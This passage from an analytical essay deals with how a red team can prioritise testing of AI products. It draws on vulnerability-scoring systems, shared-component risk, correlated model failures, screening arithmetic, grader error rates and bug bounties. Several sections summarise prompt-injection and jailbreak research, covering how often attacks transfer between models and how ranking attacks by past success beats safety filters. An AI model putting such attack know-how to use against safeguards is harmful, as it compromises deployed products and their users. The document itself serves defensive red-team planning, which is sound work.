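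But OSHA's rule was also a version of "riskiest first", and it did about half as well. It used injury rates from two years earlier, while the better rules used predictions of what inspectors would find. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is among the most hazardous today. This suggests that an AI team may gain more from updating its risk estimates than from replacing expected harm with a subtler measure.

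The simple rule may lose more in an AI portfolio than it did at OSHA. OSHA's inspectors can fine an employer who ignores them, whereas a red team usually has to persuade the product's owner. Some owners have engineers ready to make repairs and others, like Z's, have nobody, so the chance that an owner acts in time probably varies more between AI products than it did between workplaces on OSHA's lists. Those workplaces were also fairly alike, since all had reported high injury rates. They averaged 12.8 injuries that led to lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers on the main list and 7.0 on the second, compared with 2.3 across the private sector.

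The researchers also had far better data than any red team has. Their experiment covered more than 16,000 list entries, and employers had to log every work-related injury. A team that runs 30 engagements a year can't train a model to predict which products will benefit most, but it can rank products by expected harm and then ask each owner who would do the repairs and how soon. In the example, asking a few such questions would have taken Z off the testing schedule, and that change accounts for most of what V adds to a ranking by expected harm.

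### How security teams rank known vulnerabilities

Security teams have much more practice at ranking. Public catalogues list over 318,000 known software vulnerabilities, and no organisation can fix every one that affects it. Like a red team choosing which products to test, security teams try to pick the small share that will prevent the most harm. The difference is that their flaws have already been found, so the uncertainty is about whether attackers will use them.

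The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the oldest of the common methods, rates severity from 0 to 10. Its current formulas combine how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The inputs are answers to a set of questions, each with only a few possible answers. If anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without a password or a victim's help, and the damage is high on all three counts, the exploitability part is 3.89 and the impact part is 5.87. They add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8. A great many flaws have those same answers, so they all score 9.8.

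The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its scores come from a machine-learning model trained on past attacks, and new ones are published every day. They do not measure how much damage an attack would do. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers have already used. It had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026.

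Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers questions such as whether attackers are using the flaw, whether the system is exposed and how much the organisation depends on it. The answers lead to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next scheduled update.

Ranking flaws by predicted attacks can save a lot of work. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company behind EPSS, compares EPSS with the common policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS. That policy covers about 75% of the flaws that attackers used in the following month, but it requires a team to fix 50.7% of all published flaws. With EPSS, a team could cover about the same share by fixing 6%.

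The advantage is smaller when the task is to predict which flaws will be added to KEV later. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took flaws published between March and December 2025 that were not in KEV 30 days after publication, and checked which ones CISA added within the next 180 days. A team that could examine only 5% of the 38,368 flaws would have caught 16 of the 40 later additions by following EPSS, 5 by following CVSS, and about 2 by choosing at random. For flaws from the first three months of 2026, the team would have caught 3 of 11 with EPSS and 4 with CVSS, which are too few to say that either was better. In both periods, more than half of the later additions were on neither the EPSS list nor the CVSS list.

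EPSS probably looks better in its makers' comparison because that comparison includes flaws attackers were already using, which are easier to predict. The makers have also improved EPSS since. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the June 2026 version scored 0.633 on the company's measure of ranking quality, up from 0.514 for the version Martinuz and Ceravolo tested.

Their study also shows that a coarse score can leave more flaws tied than a tight budget allows for. The team following CVSS had 1,919 places to fill from the 2025 flaws, and 1,678 of them went to flaws tied at 9.8. The researchers broke ties by publication date, so most of the list depended on that date. A red team that can test only some of its medium-tier products has the same problem, and should choose its tie-breaker deliberately.

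Some criticism of EPSS goes too far. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in KEV had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before CISA listed them, and that 22.4% had no score at all. Missing scores are a real problem, but a flaw can deserve attention with a score below 0.5. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data scored only 0.035 a week after publication, which already put it in the top 5%, and CISA added it to KEV about three months later.

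The scoring methods also give conflicting results. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a Microsoft index on 600 flaws, in which only five flaws made the top 100 of all four. Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement when they applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Some disagreement is expected because severity and likelihood are different things. But severity ratings also vary on their own. A survey of 196 professional CVSS users, cited in the paper, found that the same person could rate the same flaw differently at different times.

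The US government has moved from severity scores to a decision tree. In a June 2026 directive, CISA (2026) told federal civilian agencies to consider whether a system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities. They must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in, while some low-risk flaws can wait for a system's next major upgrade. According to Tenable, a security company, CISA's initial analysis at one large agency put 1% of vulnerabilities in the three-day group and over 60% in the group that could wait.

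Someone still has to answer the questions in a decision tree. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published the relevant assessments for only 45.8% of catalogued vulnerabilities, leaving agencies to work out the rest. Garrity's employer sells such assessments, but analysts are indeed in short supply. In April, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), stopped trying to analyse every new vulnerability after submissions rose by 263% in five years. It acknowledges that its new criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can ask it to analyse a flaw it has put in the lowest class.

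A red team can adapt much of this. EPSS draws on records of attackers using about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, and no public dataset of attacks on AI products is nearly that large. CISA's questions need less data. A team can ask whether strangers can reach a product, whether attackers have already succeeded against similar ones, whether an attack could run automatically, and what a successful attacker would control. It could also copy NIST and let the owner of a low-ranked product request a test.

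### Very unlikely catastrophes

V is hardest to use when the possible harm is enormous and the chance of it is tiny. Suppose an assistant at a chemical plant could cause a disaster with a harm of 100,000, compared with 40 for Y. If the detection rate and chance of acting are the same as for Y, a test of the assistant is worth 72,000 times the chance that it has the flaw. That comes to 72 if the chance is one in a thousand, which puts the assistant at the top of the list, but only 0.07 if the chance is one in a million, which puts it at the bottom.

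The assistant ranks above Y if the chance is greater than about one in 8,300. No red team has records of thousands of similar assistants to estimate this chance from, so whether it is above or below that threshold is mostly guesswork. Averaging the guesses doesn't help much. If a team gives equal weight to one in a thousand and one in a million, the average is about one in 2,000 and the test is worth 36, almost entirely because of the higher guess. Anyone could then justify spending the whole testing budget on one product by imagining a bad enough disaster.

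Ignoring such cases is no better, and methods that rank by likelihood tend to ignore them. Hellsten and colleagues note that equipment in power substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to profit from attacking it. But a hostile state might attack it for other reasons, and the score doesn't include the consequences of a blackout.

A team can reduce its dependence on the guess by setting aside a fixed part of the year for possible catastrophes, say 12 of its 120 pair-weeks. The size of that share is also a judgement, but the organisation's leaders can make it openly, and it limits both how far the team can neglect catastrophes and how long it can spend speculating about them. The team can start with factual questions that are quick to answer. A tester may need only a day to find out whether the plant assistant can change any settings, or whether its model is capable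 enough in chemistry to be dangerous. If the answer to either is no, the team can rule out some of the ways a disaster could happen.

If the assistant only needs to read the sensors but can also change settings, the engineers should remove its ability to change settings now. They don't need to know first whether the chance of disaster was one in a thousand or one in a million. A short test can confirm that the assistant no longer has that access.

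## Testing components that many products share

The formula for V counts the harm that a test prevents in one product. But many AI products have shared components, which are models, filters, connectors or tools that several deployments use. Testing a shared component can prevent harm in every product that uses it. A connector is software that lets a model reach another system, such as a mailbox or a file store. If a company's file connector has a flaw that lets outsiders read private documents, every product that uses the connector may have the same problem.

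### Why flaws are correlated

Flaws in two products are correlated if finding one makes the other more likely. The correlation is obvious when both products run the same code, but products with different parts can share flaws too.

Engineers have sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that each team would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that when Knight and Leveson tested this idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that found a similar result for programs written by 12 language models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

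Buying models from several suppliers may therefore spread the risk less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a system is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links similar errors to model size and to a shared developer and base architecture.

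Another link between models is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) looked for the fewest distinct attacks that would compromise every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after they trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six models, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

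Testing each model alone can understate how much training on the same model's outputs weakens a group of models. In a group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced by 15% the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%. These were automated attacks on bare models, so the figures don't apply directly to products with filters and limited permissions. They suggest that a team should find out how its models were trained as well as who sells them.

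### Mapping products to components

To find its shared components, a team can add a few columns to its product inventory. Part of the invented organisation's map might look like this:

| Product | Model | Connector | Filter | What the connector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook assistant | A | Files, version 3 | Standard | Read |
| Contract drafter | A | Files, version 3 | Standard | Read and write |
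| Customer-service agent | B | Files, version 2 | None | Read |
| Meeting summariser | C, trained on A's outputs | None | Standard | Nothing |

Product owners can fill in most of this list from configuration files and purchase records. Versions matter because a flaw in version 2 of a connector may be absent from version 3. The team should also list ordinary software, since the outdated video tool that Microsoft's testers found in one service could have been in many others.

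Counting the entries in a column shows how many products depend on that component. The team can then rank components alongside individual products with the same formula for V, where h is the total harm that a flaw in the component could do across all the products that use it. A component that nobody would put in the high tier may rank first.

### One connector in 40 products

Suppose 40 of the organisation's 120 deployments use the same version of the file connector, and the team thinks there is a 25% chance the connector has a serious flaw. A full engagement on the connector takes 4 pair-weeks. Full engagements on all 40 deployments would take 160 pair-weeks, which is more than the team has in a year, and the testers would examine the same connector 40 times.

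The engagement has a detection rate of 80%. Out of 100 connectors like this one, 25 would have a serious flaw, and the testers would find it in 20 of them. They would report the other 80 as clean, but 5 of those would have a flaw they missed. After a clean result, the chance that the connector has a serious flaw is 5 in 80, or 6.25%, and such a flaw would affect all 40 products at once.

The 40 products share the connector, so either all of them have the flaw or none do. The 6.25% therefore means that the organisation still has a one in 16 chance of a problem in a third of its portfolio, not that two or three products are flawed. This is a reason to test a shared component more deeply than a single product. With 8 pair-weeks of testing and a detection rate of 96%, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.3%.

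The test is also valuable when it finds something. If a flaw would do only 5 units of harm in each of the 40 products, it would do 200 in total. With a 90% chance of acting in time, V is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 200, or 36, compared with 8.6 for the same effort on Y, the email assistant that came first in the earlier comparison. The 90% assumes that one repair fixes all 40 products. If each owner has to install the new version separately, some will be late, and the team should lower that estimate.

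### What a connector test leaves out

Comparing 4 pair-weeks with 160 overstates the saving, because 40 separate engagements would also find flaws unrelated to the connector. Suppose each product also has a 10% chance of a serious flaw of its own. The chance that a given product has at least one serious flaw is then 32.5% before the connector test and 15.6% after a clean result. Even after a clean result, on average four of the 40 products would have a serious flaw that testing the connector can't reveal.

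Many of these flaws come from how a product uses its components:

- **Permissions.** A connector that can only read files might leak a contract. With permission to write, it could also change one.
- **Data.** One product may read only the staff handbook, while another reads documents that strangers upload.
- **Instructions.** A product's owner may tell the model to carry out any requests it finds in a document, which is useful for processing forms and dangerous almost everywhere else.
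- **Users.** Employees have less reason to attack a tool than anonymous members of the public, and the organisation can trace them more easily.
- **Joins between parts.** A filter may check what users type but not what the connector brings in. Both parts then work as designed, and the product is still open to attack.

The team can reduce the gap by testing the connector in the product with the widest permissions and the least trusted documents. A clean result there is fairly good evidence about products with narrower permissions and safer data. A clean result from the handbook assistant would be much weaker evidence about the contract drafter.

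### How far attacks transfer

Two large public competitions measured how often an attack on one AI agent also works on another. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran both with government institutes and AI laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

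Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. Most attacks suited one model and one task, but some worked much more widely with small changes. One succeeded on 45% to 58% of the tasks with three Google models, and on 33% with one model each from Cohere and Meta.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later competition produced 8,648 successes from about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material an agent would read. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

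A team that breaks a product with a resistant model should therefore try the same attack on its other products immediately. It can infer much less from breaking a product with a weak model. If testers fail to break a resistant model, its weaker relatives may still be easy to break. Failure to break a weak model is some reassurance about stronger ones, but not a guarantee, since 19% to 56% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 failed on the other models, depending on the model.

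Results also transferred between tasks, but unevenly. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, but the next most widely useful group worked in only eight scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful strategies were mostly different for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. The same model could also be much more vulnerable in one role than another. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. A team that had tested only a tool-calling product would have underestimated the danger in a product that used the same model to operate a screen.

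These rates probably overstate how easily attacks move between real products. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and they knew more about each agent's task than an outside attacker usually would. The settings were simulated, so there is no comparable measurement for live products with their own filters and permissions. An attack that has worked on a model can also fail by chance when repeated on that same model, so one failed attempt on a second product is weak evidence that the product resists the attack.

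The models now have newer versions, which can behave quite differently. In the reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The team's record of which attacks work on a component therefore starts to go out of date when the supplier replaces it.

### Past success as a guide to what to try

Testers also use earlier results to decide which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) measured how well this works when a tester has only five attempts at each harmful request. The researchers ranked 30 known attack methods by their success on one set of requests, then used that order on a different set. The table shows how often at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

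| Model | Random order | Ranked by past success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 77% |

The ranking helped most on GPT-5.2, where few methods worked and the order mattered more. But success with the same ranking fell from 77% to 19% when the researchers added a filter called LlamaGuard to the model.

Much of that fall happened because the filter blocked attacks. But the ranking had also become unreliable. The method in first place dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh became the most effective. When the researchers combined past success rates with a language model's advice and the results of earlier attempts against the filter, they succeeded 34.6% of the time. A tester who kept to the old order would have greatly overestimated the protected model's safety.

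Two other defences disrupted the ranking less. With those, the old order succeeded on 62% and 51% of requests, compared with 67% and 55% for the combined method. So past results are a good place to start even on a product with different defences, but testers should be ready to reorder their list after the first few attempts. The study is about choosing attacks within a test and doesn't show how well past results predict which products have flaws. Still, a team that assumes two products are alike because they use the same model could make the same mistake if only one has a filter.

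### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models includes a formal rule for relying on earlier results. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The rule is in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (hosted by the Future of Life Institute), which covers only the most advanced models and large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

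Under the rule, a company compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. Three conditions apply to the reference model and three to the new one, and each can fail in a different way.

| Condition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or has passed a full assessment that the company reported to the EU's AI Office | An older model may qualify without ever having had a full assessment |
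| The company knows enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, which the rule assumes for its own models | Developers can be wrong about their own models |
| There are no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable | A company that looks less hard will find fewer grounds |
| The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm | Nobody may have thought of the new way yet |
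| The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk | Quick benchmarks can miss abilities that a longer test would bring out |
| No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk | A difference that nobody has examined is not a known difference |

The company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in its report to the AI Office. In return, it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. If the new model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updates that its most capable models otherwise need every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company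 also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on such a model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply the rule. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it as an illustration, not a recommendation. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests to confirm that the new model stays within the limits of the old one, but still watches for unexpected behaviour and fully assesses any risk for which the models are not alike.

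Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses similar reasoning, though the relevant passage does not cite the EU rule. It relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro for the most severe risks, because Flash is less capable and Pro had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds. Google still red-teamed Flash separately for harmful content.

That division makes sense because a model that is worse at chemistry than its reference is unlikely to be more help in making a chemical weapon, but may well be easier to trick. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% on the more capable Opus 4.5. So a red team worried about hidden instructions can't treat a smaller model as safer just because it scores lower on benchmarks.

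The rule also gives a company six months after a reference model turns out to be unsafe to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. That is far too long for a red team, because attackers who learn of a flaw in one product can try it on the others the same day.

With some changes, the rule would suit a red team. A product could rely on another product's earlier engagement if it uses the same versions of the tested components, gives them no wider permissions, reads no data from less trusted sources, and has no riskier users. Its instructions and filters should also be similar enough to the tested product's that a tester can't see a new way to attack it. The team should compare it only with a product that had its own engagement, because small differences add up over a chain of comparisons.

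If 30 of the 40 products with the file connector met these conditions, the other ten would still need their own engagements. Those engagements and the connector test would take 44 pair-weeks in total. The team should keep a list of the 30 so that it can withdraw their clean results the same day if anyone later finds a flaw in the connector.

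## Cheap screening before expert testing

Testing shared components once saves effort, but the invented team still has far more products than it can attack. It can choose among them by screening, which means running a low-effort, error-prone check on many products and having the experts test the ones it flags. The check may be an automated scan, in which software sends a product many test inputs and grades the answers, or a test that the product's own team runs with instructions from the experts.

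A check's value depends on the share of flawed products it flags (its sensitivity) and the share of sound products it flags (its false-alarm rate).

Suppose 10 of 100 products have a serious flaw, and a scan flags 60% of flawed products and 20% of sound ones. It flags 6 of the 10 flawed products and 18 of the 90 sound ones, 24 in total. Full engagements on those 24 take 96 pair-weeks and, with a detection rate of 80%, find about 4.8 of the flawed products. If the team picked 24 products at random, an average of 2.4 would be flawed, and the engagements would find about 1.9.

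The scan makes the experts two and a half times as productive, even though they still spend 72 of the 96 pair-weeks on sound products. But four of the 76 products that the scan cleared are flawed. A cleared product therefore has about a 5% chance of a serious flaw, down from 10% before the scan, so high-tier products should get their engagements whatever the scan shows. In practice, a team wouldn't know how many flawed products the scan had missed unless experts also tested a random share of the cleared ones.

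### When screening stops paying

In the table below, the team always runs 24 engagements. If the scan flags more than 24 products, the team chooses among them at random. If it flags fewer, the team uses the remaining engagements on cleared products, also chosen at random.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Products flagged | Flawed products found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 27 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 10% | 15 | 5.1 |
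| 60% | 20% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 42 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 20% | 21 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 1.9 |

Screening doesn't help when its false-alarm rate is as high as its sensitivity. For example, a scan that flags 90% of flawed products and 90% of sound ones doesn't show which products are more likely to be flawed.

Screening can also take too much expert time. An engagement on a flagged product has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 8% for a product chosen at random. If running the scan and reading its output took 58 of the 96 pair-weeks, the team would have time for fewer than ten engagements and would find no more flaws than if it skipped the scan and chose products at random.

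The third factor is how common flaws are. If one product in 100 were flawed, about 3% of flagged products would be flawed, and the team would need more than 40 engagements to find one flaw.

A scanner's published accuracy can mislead when flaws are much more common in the benchmark than in the team's portfolio. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that looks for malicious "skills", the packaged add-ons that AI agents install. In tests with nine language models on the paper's own benchmark, the scanner caught between 95% and 99.7% of the malicious skills, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.7% with GPT 5.5. Even with GPT 5.5, 93% of the flags were correct, because about 70% of the skills in the benchmark were malicious, a share implied by the error rates. In a portfolio where 10% of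 products are flawed, the same error rates would make only 37% of the flags correct.

Sensitivity is also likely to be lower for whole products than for skills, because a scanner can read through a skill's files, while many product flaws appear only in use. Sensitivity also depends heavily on the tool. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 automated attempts on the same model with each of several methods. The success rate was 8.8% or 45%, depending on how the tool chose its tests.

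### What automation finds and what people find

Microsoft's red team built an open-source tool called PyRIT to automate part of its work. PyRIT can write variations of a test input, send them to a product and score the answers. It can also repeat a test many times, which helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helped them find important flaws faster and cover more kinds of risk, but they warn against using it to take people out of red teaming.

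Experts are needed partly to score answers. A language model can tell fairly well whether an answer contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, the team needed specialists to assess answers that neither its own testers nor a model could judge. Testers also have to know what counts as harmful in different cultures. When the team tested Phi-3.5 in four languages, the refusals it learned from safety training in English carried over surprisingly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues want more evidence before assuming this holds for languages with less training data. They also think only people can judge how a distressed user might take a reply, and they are writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

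*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual testing, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges. Each challenge involved getting past a language model's protections. People who used some automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. Automation did best on tasks that needed systematic search. Manual testers sometimes did better on tasks that needed a creative idea, and when they succeeded they were often about five times faster.

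The gap probably overstates what automation adds. Participants chose their own method, and those who could write a script may well have been more skilled. The researchers also had to infer the method from behaviour, and they classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after five requests was counted as a manual failure. Each challenge also had a definite solution that software could verify, which is rarely true when testers are looking for bad medical advice.

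Automation is particularly useful for repeating old tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checked that the model resisted jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safety training) from earlier testing, then ran new rounds of automated red teaming. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes dividing an audit into tasks for software, tasks that people do with AI assistance and tasks reserved for people, which is much like what Microsoft already does.

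### How often automated graders err

Most automated scans use a language model as a grader to decide whether each answer is harmful. Comparisons with human labels show that graders' errors vary between studies. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red teamers labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks and found that their grader missed nearly a quarter of the successful ones, with miss rates of 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. The labellers were not subject specialists, so some of their labels may also be wrong. The graders in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, instead flagged many safe answers as harmful.

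| Study | Harmful answers the grader missed | Safe answers the grader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 1.1% | 16.5% |

The worst result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People reviewed 6,642 answers that one grader had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were. The models and graders were older open ones, and some of the attack methods tried thousands of variations, which gave the grader thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. Because people reviewed only flagged answers, the study can't show how many harmful answers the grader missed.

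Even a grader that wrongly flags only 2.3% of safe answers will produce about 23 false alarms when a scan collects 1,000 answers from a product whose answers are all safe. A team that treated any flagged answer as a reason for an engagement would select nearly every product. Someone should read the flagged answers first, which would take less than an hour per product at two minutes each. The team should also label a few hundred answers from its own scans, including some that the grader passed, to learn whether the grader flags too many answers or too few.

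### Light probes before heavy ones

A scan can waste effort by testing a product for attacks that require capabilities it lacks. Tencent's tool for testing AI agents avoids much of this by first working out what the agent can do. According to Yang and colleagues, if an agent lacks the capability that a type of attack requires, the tool sends at most one light probe. Otherwise, it starts with mild tests and tries stronger ones only if the agent refuses. Once it confirms one flaw of a given type, it stops looking for more of that type. It also reports how many exchanges the scan used.

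In the invented portfolio, the staff handbook assistant can only read files, while the contract drafter can also change them. A scan built this way would send the assistant one probe about changing files and save the rest for the drafter. The first step is the weak point because the tool profiles each agent from the agent's own answers, which may be wrong. The team can guard against this by comparing each profile with the team's map of products and components.

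Stopping a scan at the first confirmed flaw works for screening, because one serious flaw is enough to justify a follow-up. But because the scan stops there, the number of flaws it reports doesn't show how bad a product is. The length of the follow-up is a separate decision, though the experts may save time by starting from what the scan found.

### What is scarce when machine testing is cheap

Machine testing has become much cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skills on simulated company networks. Using AISI's data on an earlier network, Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* estimates that each complete success by Claude Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert would have cost $1,750 to $2,625. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a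 much better defended network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 and its fastest run at about $50.

Bowley's figures are rough, and $168 isn't a reliable budget for testing a product. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and breaking into a network is a different task from finding out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. AISI also spent five months building the network, so most of the expense was in preparing the test. Machines also can't yet do everything that experts can. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" class.

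A team can now afford to run far more machine tests than its experts can check the results of. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which staff from nine UK government organisations used AI models to search public government code for weaknesses. They identified 407 for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, not counting their own time. The centre found that AI agents produced possible findings "far faster than humans can validate them".

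*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes a more extreme case from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 and take 1,780 hours, or about 22 of the invented team's 120 pair-weeks, before anyone had fixed anything. The half hour is an assumption and may be too low. Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, says each vulnerability report takes hours or days to assess. Better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

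A second tool may add more new findings to check than it confirms. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes a comparison of AI tools that check code. With so little agreement, either each tool missed most of the real flaws or many of the findings were false. Either way, a person has to examine nearly all of them.

Software can do some of the filtering. One team in the UK government pilot passed its results through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. In one case, the system downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member still checked every line. According to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub's security researchers also check every report from their AI audits.

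Ranking the findings also requires people who know the product. Stenberg considers AI very good at finding bugs but weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. A bug that exposes the staff handbook may hardly matter, while the same bug in the customer-service agent could expose thousands of customers' records. The red team should therefore first validate the findings that would be most harmful if real, rather than follow the tool's order.

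The capacity to fix flaws can also limit what testing achieves. At curl, repairs are usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw, and the UK organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses they found, but elsewhere repairs are often slow or impossible. Suppose the invented organisation's product owners can repair only three products a year. A better scan that raised the number of flawed products found from 4.8 to 6.4 would then help only by letting the owners choose three with more serious flaws. The team would do more good by helping them repair a fourth product.

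### Outside testers and bug bounties

An organisation can also run a bug bounty, in which it pays members of the public for each valid flaw they report. The Gray Swan AI competitions showed that outsiders can find a lot, but their contributions are uneven. In the challenges that Mulla and colleagues studied, 41% of participants solved nothing, and one person made 18% of all the attempts. The number of people who sign up is therefore a poor guide to how much testing an organisation will get.

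AI has made bug reports much easier to write. In February 2026, the curl project ended its bug bounty because too many reports were worthless AI output, some describing functions and crashes that did not exist. Later, many good reports began to arrive, which helped the software but still left the maintainers overloaded. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes a similar change across bug bounties, with useful and useless reports both up about tenfold. At that rate, the average report is as good as before, but the organisation has ten times as many to read.

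Outsiders may also overlap more than you'd expect from their number. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) argues that bounty hunters who all use the same AI models share the same blind spots, so human expertise is still valuable. Sprague runs HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, and has an interest in that conclusion. But curl gets duplicate reports from people running the same tools, and the evidence that different models make similar mistakes also supports the argument.

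A small team may gain more from a few outsiders who know something its own members don't. Microsoft is building a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and technical fields to join its red-team operations. It also funds university labs, but they choose their own research and don't take on products that Microsoft needs tested. Invited specialists can also test an internal product under a confidentiality agreement, while a public bounty suits only products that the public can already use.

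Outside help still takes up the team's time. If a bounty brought the invented team ten reports a week and each took four hours to assess, the work would take 26 pair-weeks a year, enough for six or seven full engagements. If the team spent that time on products flagged by the scan, it would find about 1.3 flawed products. Leaving aside the payments, the bounty would be a better use of the team's time if it exposed at least two equally serious flaws a year that the team would otherwise have missed.

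## How deep to go and when to stop

Once screening has identified the products to test, the team has to decide how long each engagement should last. Longer engagements find more, but each extra week adds less than the one before. Under the invented organisation's detection formula, the fourth pair-week raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points and the eighth by only 2. A team can therefore gain by leaving an important product and starting on a less important one.

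### Koopman's rule

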